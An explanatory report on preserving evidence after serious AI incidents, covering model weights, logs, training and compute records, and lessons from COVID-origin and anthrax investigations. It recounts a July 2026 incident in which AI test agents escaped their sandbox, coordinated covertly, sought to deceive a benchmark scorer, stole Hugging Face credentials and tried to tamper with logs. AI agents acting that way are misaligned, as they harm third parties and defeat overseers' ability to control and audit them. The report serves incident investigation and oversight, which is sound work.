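# Preserving evidence after serious AI incidents: what must be kept, who holds it and who may examine it

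## What evidence an AI incident leaves and how it gets lost

When an AI system does serious damage, investigators have to work out which system acted, what it did and why, mostly from computer records. Preserving evidence means keeping those records intact long enough for people other than the developer to check them. This is most needed after a serious incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its developer's control. Aviation, health care and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting detailed data on accidents and near misses. AI had little of the kind in 2025. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public databases of AI incidents drew mainly on news articles and voluntary reports, and lacked the logs and system details that would reveal a cause.

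The company that built the system usually holds nearly all of those details and has the most to lose from them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm uses another company's AI assistant. The assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect its own logs and the instructions it gave the assistant. The provider can also search the model and its training data, where it finds poisoned examples. The regulator starts with only the reported outputs, and by the time it asks for more, the provider has updated the model. The evidence that best explains an incident is therefore often the hardest for the injured party to reach. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what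 they find.

None of this requires bad faith. Most of the losses described below come from ordinary housekeeping.

### Four kinds of evidence

The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever has them can run it. Investigators can use them to establish which model acted and what it can do, by putting the same model back into a similar situation and watching. Providers seldom lose weights by accident and more often replace them. A company that serves a model over the internet can swap in a new version without telling anyone, and later tests then examine a different model. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the problem. Nobody outside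 the company can test this explanation without the versions from before and after the update.

Logs and transcripts show what the system did, in what order and on whose instructions. A log is an automatic list of events. A transcript is the full record of one run by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software tools), including its reasoning text, its actions and the results it received. This kind of evidence disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it is lost. They put the chips' working memory first, which new data may overwrite within a single request. The exact text the model was processing is second, and it usually disappears when the request ends unless the server logged it.

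Even records that reach a disk may not stay there long. OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse by business users of its models for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation. When an agent works in a container, a temporary computer hosted by OpenAI, the container's files are deleted when it expires, according to the same documentation. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant, and found that it deletes log files older than 24 hours. They also found that some model providers send the assistant only a summary of the model's reasoning and encrypt the original, so an investigator who seizes the user's computer can read only the summary.

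Commercial pressure reduces retention further. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company will keep neither their prompts nor the model's responses once it has processed a request. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' retention, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption for its Fable models. Under zero retention, the evidence survives only if the customer keeps a copy.

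Training records are the data, code, settings, reward signals and checkpoints that show how a model was made. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume from there. These records can help explain why a model behaves as it does and whether its developer had any warning. But engineers save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and they no longer need an old one for that once a newer one is safe. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds frequent checkpoints in memory and purges them once a full copy has reached permanent storage. Training data can also be deleted. The system in *BatchWeave* (2026) deletes prepared data when no live checkpoint refers to it, which in one test cut peak storage from about 35 gibibytes to under 10.

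Small teams that train models on rented machines can lose their training records when those machines shut down. The developers of a Tamil language model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), copied checkpoints off their rented machine during the run, then noticed that the step-by-step measurements and logs still existed only on that machine. They noticed this in time and set the machine to shut down only after the run's records were safe.

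Compute records show which chips ran which jobs, when and for how long. They help to establish whether a developer carried out an undisclosed training run, or whether a copy of a model is still running somewhere. A cloud company often holds them, which gives investigators a source outside the developer. Usage and billing records may be the only evidence when the model itself is out of reach, according to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave. Investigators can estimate computing time from a bill. For example, the Tamil project's main training run cost about $4,765, which comes to 149.3 hours at the list price of $31.92 an hour. A bill does not show what the chips were doing, so investigators also need job logs, which have no accounting purpose and which an operator may clear when the rental ends.

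The response to an incident destroys evidence too. Engineers stop the agent, reset its container, change the passwords, patch the flaw and perhaps replace the model. These steps are sensible, but each changes the systems that investigators would need to examine. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email extract confidential data, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators would need the activity logs, the reasoning text and a record of what the patch changed to judge why the assistant complied and whether the repair was adequate. People and AI agents can also interfere with evidence deliberately. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes an outside investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reports that agents had tried to tamper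 with logs.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

Running a sealed copy of the model would not be enough to settle most disputes, for two reasons.

A model's output varies from run to run. Gruber and Hilgert gave the assistant OpenClaw identical tasks and held fixed everything they could control, but its behavior still varied. Asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic chores. They trace the variation to chance in the model's choice of words, small differences in the text assembled for it on each run, and changing responses from outside services. Failing to reproduce the harm in a rerun therefore does not clear the model, and reproducing it shows only that the model can act that way, not that it did so during the incident.

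An AI system's behaviour also depends on what surrounds the model. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. If so, an investigator with only a perfect copy of Grok's weights would have missed the cause. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs for every component of an agent, along with the version and settings in force and the state of each tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun go further and call for a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed action and the exact model and configuration behind it. Without that link, an outsider has to assume that the model being examined is the one that caused the harm.

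Staeves and colleagues rank the model low for a different reason, which is that nobody can yet interpret it reliably. Established methods can recover what an AI system did, but no technique can yet determine from the weights what a model was meant to do or whether someone planted a behaviour on purpose. They therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary paperwork and treat the model as a last resort. They tested their catalogue on the US investigation of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Of the 30 AI-related items they found in the public file, 26 were documents such as policies, system descriptions and audits. The other four were sensor data and the system's outputs. The trained model was not among them.

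That is a fair argument about where to look first, but it doesn't justify discarding the weights. An agent built on a large language model depends on its weights for far more of its behaviour than a 2018 test car with written braking rules did. Methods for examining weights may also improve after an incident, and investigators can use them only if the weights have been kept.

### Four questions to settle in advance

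A preservation duty is an obligation not to delete or alter specified evidence for a set period after a defined event. Its drafters must decide what evidence must be kept, what event starts the duty, who holds the evidence, and who may examine it. Debates about AI evidence tend to confuse these questions, treating a duty to keep a file as if it were also a duty to hand it over.

Custody means physical or legal control of evidence, and it does not have to include permission to read it. OpenAI is developing a storage option for business customers in which the company would hold their content in encrypted form and only the customers would hold the keys. A regulator, a court or a foreign laboratory could keep a sealed copy of a model on similar terms. Whoever has custody also needs a chain of custody, a documented account of everyone who held or handled the evidence and what they did with it.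 Without it, a party that dislikes the findings can say that somebody changed the files. Staeves and colleagues note that the location of the evidence determines which country's legal process applies.

It is much easier to agree on what must be kept, who holds it and who may examine it before an incident than after one. Afterwards, each party can guess whom the evidence will hurt. A developer that expects the transcripts to look bad has reason to argue about scope and confidentiality, and even if it loses the argument, records will continue to be deleted on schedule during the dispute. The injured party will ask for everything. Before the incident, neither knows which side it will be on. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July 2026 as a customer whose own data might be affected,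 and three days later found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

Countries can partly predict which side of a request they will be on. One that is home to several leading developers can expect to be asked for evidence more often than it asks, and it will bargain accordingly. But agreeing in advance has two other advantages, which don't depend on what countries can predict. First, some evidence, such as the exact text a model received, exists only if a system recorded it at the time, so a later agreement cannot recover it. Second, if a rule already required the developer to keep a file, its absence is a breach in itself, whatever the file contained, whereas without such a rule its absence proves nothing.

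### What it costs to keep

The figures below are illustrative and are meant to help in judging how much such a duty can reasonably demand. They assume a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and agent runs of five million tokens each. A token is a word or piece of a word and takes up about four bytes.

| Evidence | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |
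| One checkpoint that can resume training | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 terabytes |
| A thousand such checkpoints | 1,000 × 14 terabytes | 14 petabytes |
| A thousand transcripts | 1,000 × 5 million × 4 bytes | 20 gigabytes |

The figure of 14 bytes per parameter comes from Han and colleagues. Two bytes hold the working copy of the parameter. The other twelve hold a more precise master copy and two running averages, which the training procedure uses to decide how far to move the parameter next. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that training resumed without those averages can change abruptly or become noisy, so anyone who wants to replay a stretch of training faithfully needs all 14 bytes. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a checkpoint size of 980 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, which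 is also 14 bytes per parameter.

The training cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes. At that rate, a thousand checkpoints cover about three and a half days, and a ninety-day run would produce nearly 26,000. For the trillion-parameter model, those would take up some 360 petabytes, so a rule could not sensibly require developers to keep them all.

The final weights alone are cheaper to keep. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, and called this step "small and low-cost". An experimental model that went wrong in early testing might fall outside that promise. Transcripts are cheaper still. The thousand in the table take up one seven-hundred-thousandth of the space of the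 thousand checkpoints. A thousand is a realistic number, since Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received more than that from OpenAI, unredacted, when it helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Screenshots and downloaded files would add to the total, perhaps a good deal. The serious objection to keeping transcripts is that they contain customers' private business.

Developers therefore mainly have to choose which checkpoints and bulk training data to keep. A developer could strip most checkpoints down to the weights, at 2 terabytes each, which would let investigators test how the model behaved at that point but not resume its training from there. It could keep full checkpoints only at a few important points, such as the start and end of each training stage. Compression is a less attractive option. A tool built by Sun and colleagues made total checkpoint storage 4.3 times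 smaller in one test by saving only some layers of the model each time, so the copy it reassembles mixes layers from different moments. That copy is good enough to restart a crashed run, but it is weaker as evidence because the model it contains never existed at any single point in the training.

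## Disease outbreaks: what was lost when no one had to keep it

Investigators have tried since 2020 to establish where COVID-19 came from, but no rule agreed beforehand required anyone to keep the evidence. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a panel of scientists known as SAGO weighed two main explanations. People may have caught the virus from animals, perhaps at the city's Huanan seafood market, or it may have escaped through a research accident. The panel judged that the published science favours the first explanation. It could neither confirm nor rule out the second because it never received the records needed to test it. What happened to the evidence is easier to establish, and Chinese officials have confirmed much of it.

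### The order to hand over samples or destroy them

On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission, in effect the health ministry, ordered laboratories that already held samples from the coronavirus outbreak to pass them to institutions chosen by the government or destroy them "on the spot". The order also barred anyone from releasing information about the outbreak without authorisation. *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, made the text public after the group sued the US State Department for documents.

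Official sources support the main points of the campaign group's machine translation, which would be weak evidence on its own. In January 2020 the Guangdong Health Commission (2020) told laboratories in the southern province to follow a national notice on managing biological samples and related research during major outbreaks. Liu Dengfeng, an official of the national commission, confirmed that May that the commission had issued a guideline on 3 January, according to Xinhua's *China's sharing coronavirus strains with international community active and open* (2020). He gave biosafety as the reason, because the cause of the pneumonia was unknown and the commission wanted to prevent leaks. In a fuller quotation in The Nation Thailand's *China debunks allegations of coronavirus cover-up*, he said that laboratories unable to store samples properly had to destroy them on site or send them to professional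 storage institutions.

The biosafety reason deserves some weight, since the related SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. But Liu described a rule for laboratories that could not store samples safely, while the order as translated covered every laboratory that had obtained samples before 3 January. Biosafety also does not explain the ban on releasing information. And there were safe alternatives to destroying the samples, because heat or chemicals can make a virus harmless while leaving much of its genetic material readable.

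In an earlier outbreak, when SARS reappeared in Guangdong at the end of 2003, Chinese authorities ordered the destruction of civets and raccoon dogs at the Xinyuan market but also had the culled animals swabbed. Fourteen of 18 tested positive. According to WHO, scientists later used these viruses to reconstruct how SARS changed genetically as it emerged in people.

Nobody outside China knows how much the 2020 order destroyed. Liu gives no figure in either press report, and some samples presumably went into official storage. Anonymous US intelligence officials told the New York Times that the destruction had hampered the search for the origin, but warned against overstating the importance of the lost samples. The policy outlasted the emergency, and China Daily (2023) reported a commission notice requiring laboratories to deposit virus strains in official storage within six months after an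 experiment or else destroy them promptly.

### Data that disappeared and came back

The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, kept a database of its samples that outsiders could consult online. Amateur investigators who examined the site's monitoring data found that the database went offline on 12 September 2019, three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, though it may have been reachable at times after that. Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's bat research, said the institute took it down because of repeated hacking attempts. Peter Daszak, a member of the international team that visited Wuhan in early 2021, said the team did not ask to see the contents. His organisation had worked with the institute.

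Taking the database offline made any later release less useful as evidence. No outsider has published a complete earlier copy, so if the institute put the database back online, nobody could tell whether it had changed the contents in the meantime. Going offline does not destroy a database, though, and the timing alone shows little.

The best documented loss is of virus sequences from Wuhan patients. Researchers at Wuhan University deposited them in March 2020 in the Sequence Read Archive, a US government repository that is meant to be permanent. In June 2020 they asked the archive to withdraw the sequences, and it deleted the files. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, noticed that a table in another paper listed entries missing from the archive. *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data* (2021) explains how he recovered them. The archive had also begun storing its data on Google's cloud,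 so Bloom worked out the addresses of the missing files from the pattern of the others and found 97 of the 99 still there. Other people had saved the remaining two. He reconstructed 13 partial sequences from early in the epidemic.

The Wuhan researchers had told the archive that they were updating the data and had submitted them to another website. Bloom could find no other public copy. In July 2021, after he had posted his findings, a Chinese vice-minister of health said instead that the journal that published the study had mistakenly dropped the statement about where the data were, and that the researchers took this to mean they should remove the data too. By then the files had appeared in a Chinese database. Outsiders can compare the two explanations only because the US archive kept and released the original emails.

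Débarre and Hensel (2025) argue in *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data* that the loss mattered less than it first seemed. They point out that the submitters had dated the samples to 30 January 2020 from the start. Bloom's dataset already included 507 full sequences from before February, so a few partial ones from the end of January added little. Débarre and Hensel also note that a withdrawal should have hidden the files from searches without deleting them, which makes the archive partly responsible for the loss.

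Bloom replied in *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree* (2025) that researchers sometimes enter only approximate dates. All 16 hospital samples in the same study carry the date 12 February, although the study reports that they were collected over two days. The genetic data were recovered intact, but experts still disagree about how much to rely on the date. To judge it, they have what the submitters entered in a form field and the submitters' description of the samples as "early in the epidemic".

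Bloom argues more broadly that the surviving evidence is skewed. Only 13 of the patients who fell ill before 31 December 2019 have a published virus sequence. Twelve of those 13 had worked at or visited the Huanan market, compared with about a third of all 174 known patients from that December. Someone who looked only at the sequences would conclude that nearly every early patient had been to the market. A gap like this can mislead more than a larger random one, and a bigger sample with the same bias would not correct it.

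The clean-up of the market destroyed some evidence that swabs did not capture. Local health officials took the first samples on 30 December 2019, and the authorities closed the market for disinfection on 1 January. By the end of March they had collected 923 samples from stalls, drains and other surfaces, of which 73 tested positive for the virus. Another 457 samples came from animals. All were negative, but none came from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. WHO's panel thought many animals had probably gone before anyone could test them.

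The detailed genetic data from the swabs reached outsiders three years later, partly by accident. Early in 2023 China's disease control agency placed them on GISAID, an international database of virus sequences, and researchers from several countries downloaded them before access closed again. The agency said the data belonged to a paper it was revising for publication, according to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023). The researchers found raccoon dog DNA in samples that also contained the virus. This shows that the animals had been at the market shortly before it closed, but not that they were infected. If the same analysis had come out in early 2020, investigators could have gone to the farms that supplied those stalls while the animals were still there and the sellers' memories were fresh.

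### What the WHO's experts asked for

The panel's 2025 report gives an unusually full list of requests that were not met. WHO asked for 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 that Chinese researchers had already uploaded to a Chinese database, but it did not receive them. WHO also has no precise information on which animals the Wuhan markets sold, how many, or where they came from. China refused its requests for staff health records, safety audits and interviews at two Wuhan laboratories. The 2021 international team had received verbal assurances about safety at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but had not physically inspected it.

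China disputes the need for the requests and the motives behind them. Its government considers the work on origins inside China finished, and has proposed investigating laboratories in other countries that have done coronavirus research. Three days after the panel reported, the National Health Commission said the report contained false information and "groundless requirements", and blamed manipulation by certain countries and individuals, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Other countries also withheld material. WHO asked for the data behind US intelligence assessments of the origin but did not receive them, and Germany replied that its own report was still in preparation. The panel saw no raw data from any source.

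These refusals of access also conceal whether the evidence still exists. The laboratories' health records from autumn 2019 may still be on file or may have disappeared years ago. If they showed no suspicious illness and are now gone, the institute has lost its best means of clearing itself. A duty to keep and list such records, even under seal, would have let outsiders tell whether the government was withholding a file or no longer had it. In *COVID's origins* (2026), published in Nature, 23 of the panel's 27 original members wrote that there could be no certainty until the requests were met or more data appeared.

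Where someone had kept material, it did settle questions. Italian scientists reported antibodies to the virus in blood taken as early as September 2019, which would have put the start of the pandemic months earlier and perhaps outside China. WHO arranged for a laboratory in Rotterdam to test what remained of the samples, and the laboratory could not confirm the result. In Wuhan, Chinese scientists tested 43,850 blood donations from before 2020 and reported no antibodies to the virus. CNN reported in October 2021 that the Wuhan blood centre kept samples for two years in case a donation led to a lawsuit. A rule written for another purpose had therefore preserved some of the most useful evidence in the city, but the two years were about to run out for samples from the months that mattered.

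### Sverdlovsk and Iowa State

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The KGB, the Soviet security service, seized the hospital records, but Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two pathologists who had carried out the autopsies, hid tissue, slides and notes. In 1993 they and two colleagues published an analysis of 42 cases, which indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores. A year later Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who had interviewed the victims' families, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that contaminated meat would not produce.

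In 1998 an American team extracted anthrax DNA from tissue samples of 11 victims, using a technique that did not exist in 1979. In 2016 another group sequenced the bacterium's genome from two of the autopsy specimens and found no sign of genetic engineering. Nobody in 1979 could have known which tests would become possible, which is a reason to keep original material as well as the reports about it.

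Sverdlovsk is a discouraging model for preservation, though. The evidence survived because two people took a personal risk, and it came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It had no formal chain of custody, so a sceptic could have asked what had happened to the jars in the meantime. The map of the victims, which Meselson's team had compiled separately, did much to resolve such doubts.

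In October 2001, while letters containing anthrax spores were killing people in the United States, Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection, more than 100 vials gathered over seven decades. The university was worried about guarding the collection and did not conceal its plan to destroy it. It had consulted the FBI and the federal disease control agency, and neither objected. The New York Times reported the following month that scientists inside and outside government feared that important evidence had been lost. The attacker had used a strain called Ames, after the university's home town, and a match with an old vial might have helped to show where the spores came from.

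The loss was probably less serious than it looked, because the Ames strain turned out to come from a dead cow in Texas and got its name from a misread mailing label. But the university and the FBI did not know that when they allowed the vials to be destroyed. They had treated the collection purely as a hazard, and nobody involved was responsible for asking whether it might also be evidence.

In the same investigation, a duplicate sample preserved evidence that would otherwise have been lost. In 2002 Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whom the FBI eventually named as the attacker, submitted a sample from his laboratory in the wrong kind of tube, and the FBI's repository threw its copy away. The geneticist Paul Keim had kept a second copy in Arizona, and tests years later showed that it shared the genetic markers of the spores in the letters. Ivins died before any trial, and a review by the US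 National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish the source.

### What the health treaties require

The main treaty on outbreaks is the International Health Regulations. Governments amended them in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. The amendments create a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to designate an authority to carry out the rules. Under the regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. It must then keep giving WHO the public health information available to it, such as laboratory results and the source of the risk.

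Governments have to report only the information "available" to them. A government that has destroyed its early samples has nothing to report about them, and the regulations do not forbid the destruction. WHO can ask questions and offer to send experts, but the government may decline the visit. Governments also must not keep personal health data that they process under the regulations longer than necessary. That is a sensible privacy rule, but because the regulations don't also require governments to preserve records, an official who deletes early patient files can cite the treaty in support.

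In the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, countries promise better surveillance and safer laboratories. A planned system would also have them share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly in return for a share of vaccines and treatments. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex with the details of this system, which they were still negotiating in August 2025. The system would help later investigators by placing copies abroad early, but it is meant for making vaccines, and one good sample of the virus is enough for that. An inquiry into origins needs the first patients' samples, the market's sales records and the laboratories' logbooks, and the agreement does not oblige anyone to keep them. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, work under rules that require each sample to be divided so that several laboratories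 can test it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Digital evidence removes much of the dilemma the Chinese laboratories faced. Biological samples are scarce and testing uses them up, so the Rotterdam laboratory could recheck only what the Italians had left. A developer can copy a file exactly, seal one copy for investigators and keep working with the other.

A sealed model cannot infect a technician, but a thief could run it. Encryption prevents this unless the thief also has the key, and the developer, a court and a third party could each hold part of that key. A developer would therefore have little basis for arguing after a serious incident, as the Chinese commission did about the virus, that destroying the model is the safest course.

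Forgery is a greater danger with computer files than with virus samples, because investigators can check a virus's mutations against those in other samples. To test the disputed date of the Wuhan sequences, Débarre and Hensel compared their mutations with those in samples taken elsewhere in the city on 25 and 26 January 2020. One mutation appeared in 5 of the 13 recovered sequences and 17 of the 42 others, roughly what one would expect if both sets came from the same week. A server log offers few such checks, and someone with the right access can delete one line and leave the rest looking normal. The developer therefore has to make later changes detectable when the files are saved, for instance by giving an outsider a short fingerprint (a hash) of each one.

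Investigators of AI incidents also have less time. Scientists could still analyse the Sverdlovsk tissue after 37 years in storage, whereas the AI assistant OpenClaw deletes its log files after a day. A pandemic virus also copies itself as it spreads. By April 2025 the GISAID database held more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus, so scientists anywhere could study its later evolution without China's permission. An AI agent's run may leave only one complete transcript, on its developer's servers, with fragments held by the victim and perhaps a cloud company. If the developer deletes the transcript, investigators have no later copies from which to reconstruct it. In this respect, a duty to preserve evidence matters more for AI than for disease.

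AI incidents also differ in who holds the evidence. In Wuhan, the government that controlled the evidence also decided who could see it, and foreign investigators had no court to turn to. An AI company answers to courts and regulators at home, which can order it to keep a file and punish it if the file disappears. This helps foreign investigators only if the company's government cooperates, and a government that regards its AI industry as a strategic asset may not.

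Private companies can also hold the copy an inquiry needs. Bloom recovered the Wuhan sequences because they remained on Google's servers after being deleted from the US archive. He warns that this works only sometimes, and it depends on a company having stored a second copy.

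## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and the evidence its investigators had

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software, and was running them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the problems were impossible to solve. The agents got out of the environment, found one another on an improvised message board and looked for ways to cheat. They took credentials, four private code repositories and some private datasets from Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public.

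Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team have each published an account of the attack, based on different records. The accounts disagree in places, and most of the disagreements result from which records had been kept.

### From the first alerts to disclosure

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Its technical report of 26 August describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The agents were using an internal package server, which stores software they may install, as a message board. On-call staff decided the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. After an alert on 5 July, responders found signs that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline that day and "preserved its storage". A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

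The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Shortly before they did, at 17:11, computing units and storage volumes that the agents had created in OpenAI's cloud were deleted. OpenAI lists the deletion in its timeline but does not say whether its staff or the agents carried it out.

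In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages, shut down six computing units and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Reinstalling a machine without copying it first destroys whatever an intruder left there.

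In one instance OpenAI did save files before removing them. The agents had been keeping stolen material in a user's account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the saved files and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company had enough evidence alone to be sure that the agents were linked to the break-in, but the match between their records established it. OpenAI announced its role the next day, 21 July.

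### What happened to the first message board

The agents had been leaving one another messages on the old package server since May, and the published accounts differ on what happened to those messages. OpenAI's report says the server's storage was preserved on 5 July. The outside team's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that OpenAI switched to a fresh server on 6 July and attested that this wiped all the messages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and says OpenAI deleted the messages after the outage.

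These accounts can all be true if the new server started empty and the old one's disks went into storage. The messages would then have disappeared from the live system but stayed in OpenAI's possession. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI quotes the board's first message and dates it to 17:06 on 12 May. Its staff also showed messages at Black Hat that agents had left in the months before the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). But OpenAI could have taken these messages from the agents' transcripts or from network logs, so this evidence does not prove that the old disks are intact and readable. Neither OpenAI nor the outside team explains the discrepancy.

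If the disks survive, they may show how the agents began sharing exploits. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July. It came from the agent believed to have first gained administrator access to the server, on 26 June, and shows the agent finding a message board that others were already using. The team had no messages from the next ten days and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

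According to OpenAI's report, the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the compromised server. They saved its storage anyway, presumably because security teams routinely do so after a break-in. A duty to preserve evidence can therefore work before anyone understands what has happened, provided its trigger is easy to recognise, as an administrator-level takeover of a server is. The agents' notes to one another in May were much harder to recognise as a trigger, although an OpenAI team had noticed them by the end of that month.

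### The logs on a third party's machine

Hugging Face investigated the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system that had taken many thousands of actions and states that the model behind it was still unknown. The company had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

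Its fuller reconstruction, published in late July, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. Much of the evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither company, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. The agents had taken over the sandbox and ran their campaign from it. While Hugging Face was fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It then matched the commands in them with its own platform's logs.

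Nobody had arranged for those logs to be available. Hugging Face recovered only part of them, and only because it acted while the sandbox was still running. If Modal or its customer had closed the sandbox first, Hugging Face might have had only the evidence from its own systems. For a few days, that customer held some of the best evidence of a serious incident at two other companies, though its only fault was leaving an application exposed.

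Some of the code and data that the agents sent was encrypted. Hugging Face used AI to decipher most of it and to sort the agents' actions. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI could turn the filters off for them. An investigator without the developer's cooperation needs to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

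Hugging Face's logs record what the agents did but not why. The company inferred that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to deceive it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining the answer illegitimately.

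That finding is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The team did not have time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Readers could not see what the disagreement is about if only the victim's logs had survived.

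### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry began on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions:

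1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resemble questions that METR had published the day before as a model for such inquiries.

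The researchers were to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries. The full set reached them late on the last day. Most of its entries were fragments of files, and when pieced together the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had copied the entries from the server on 20 July.

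The team then tested whether it had been given enough transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and searched the roughly 285 transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find the agents that broke in but misses most of the agents that helped them.

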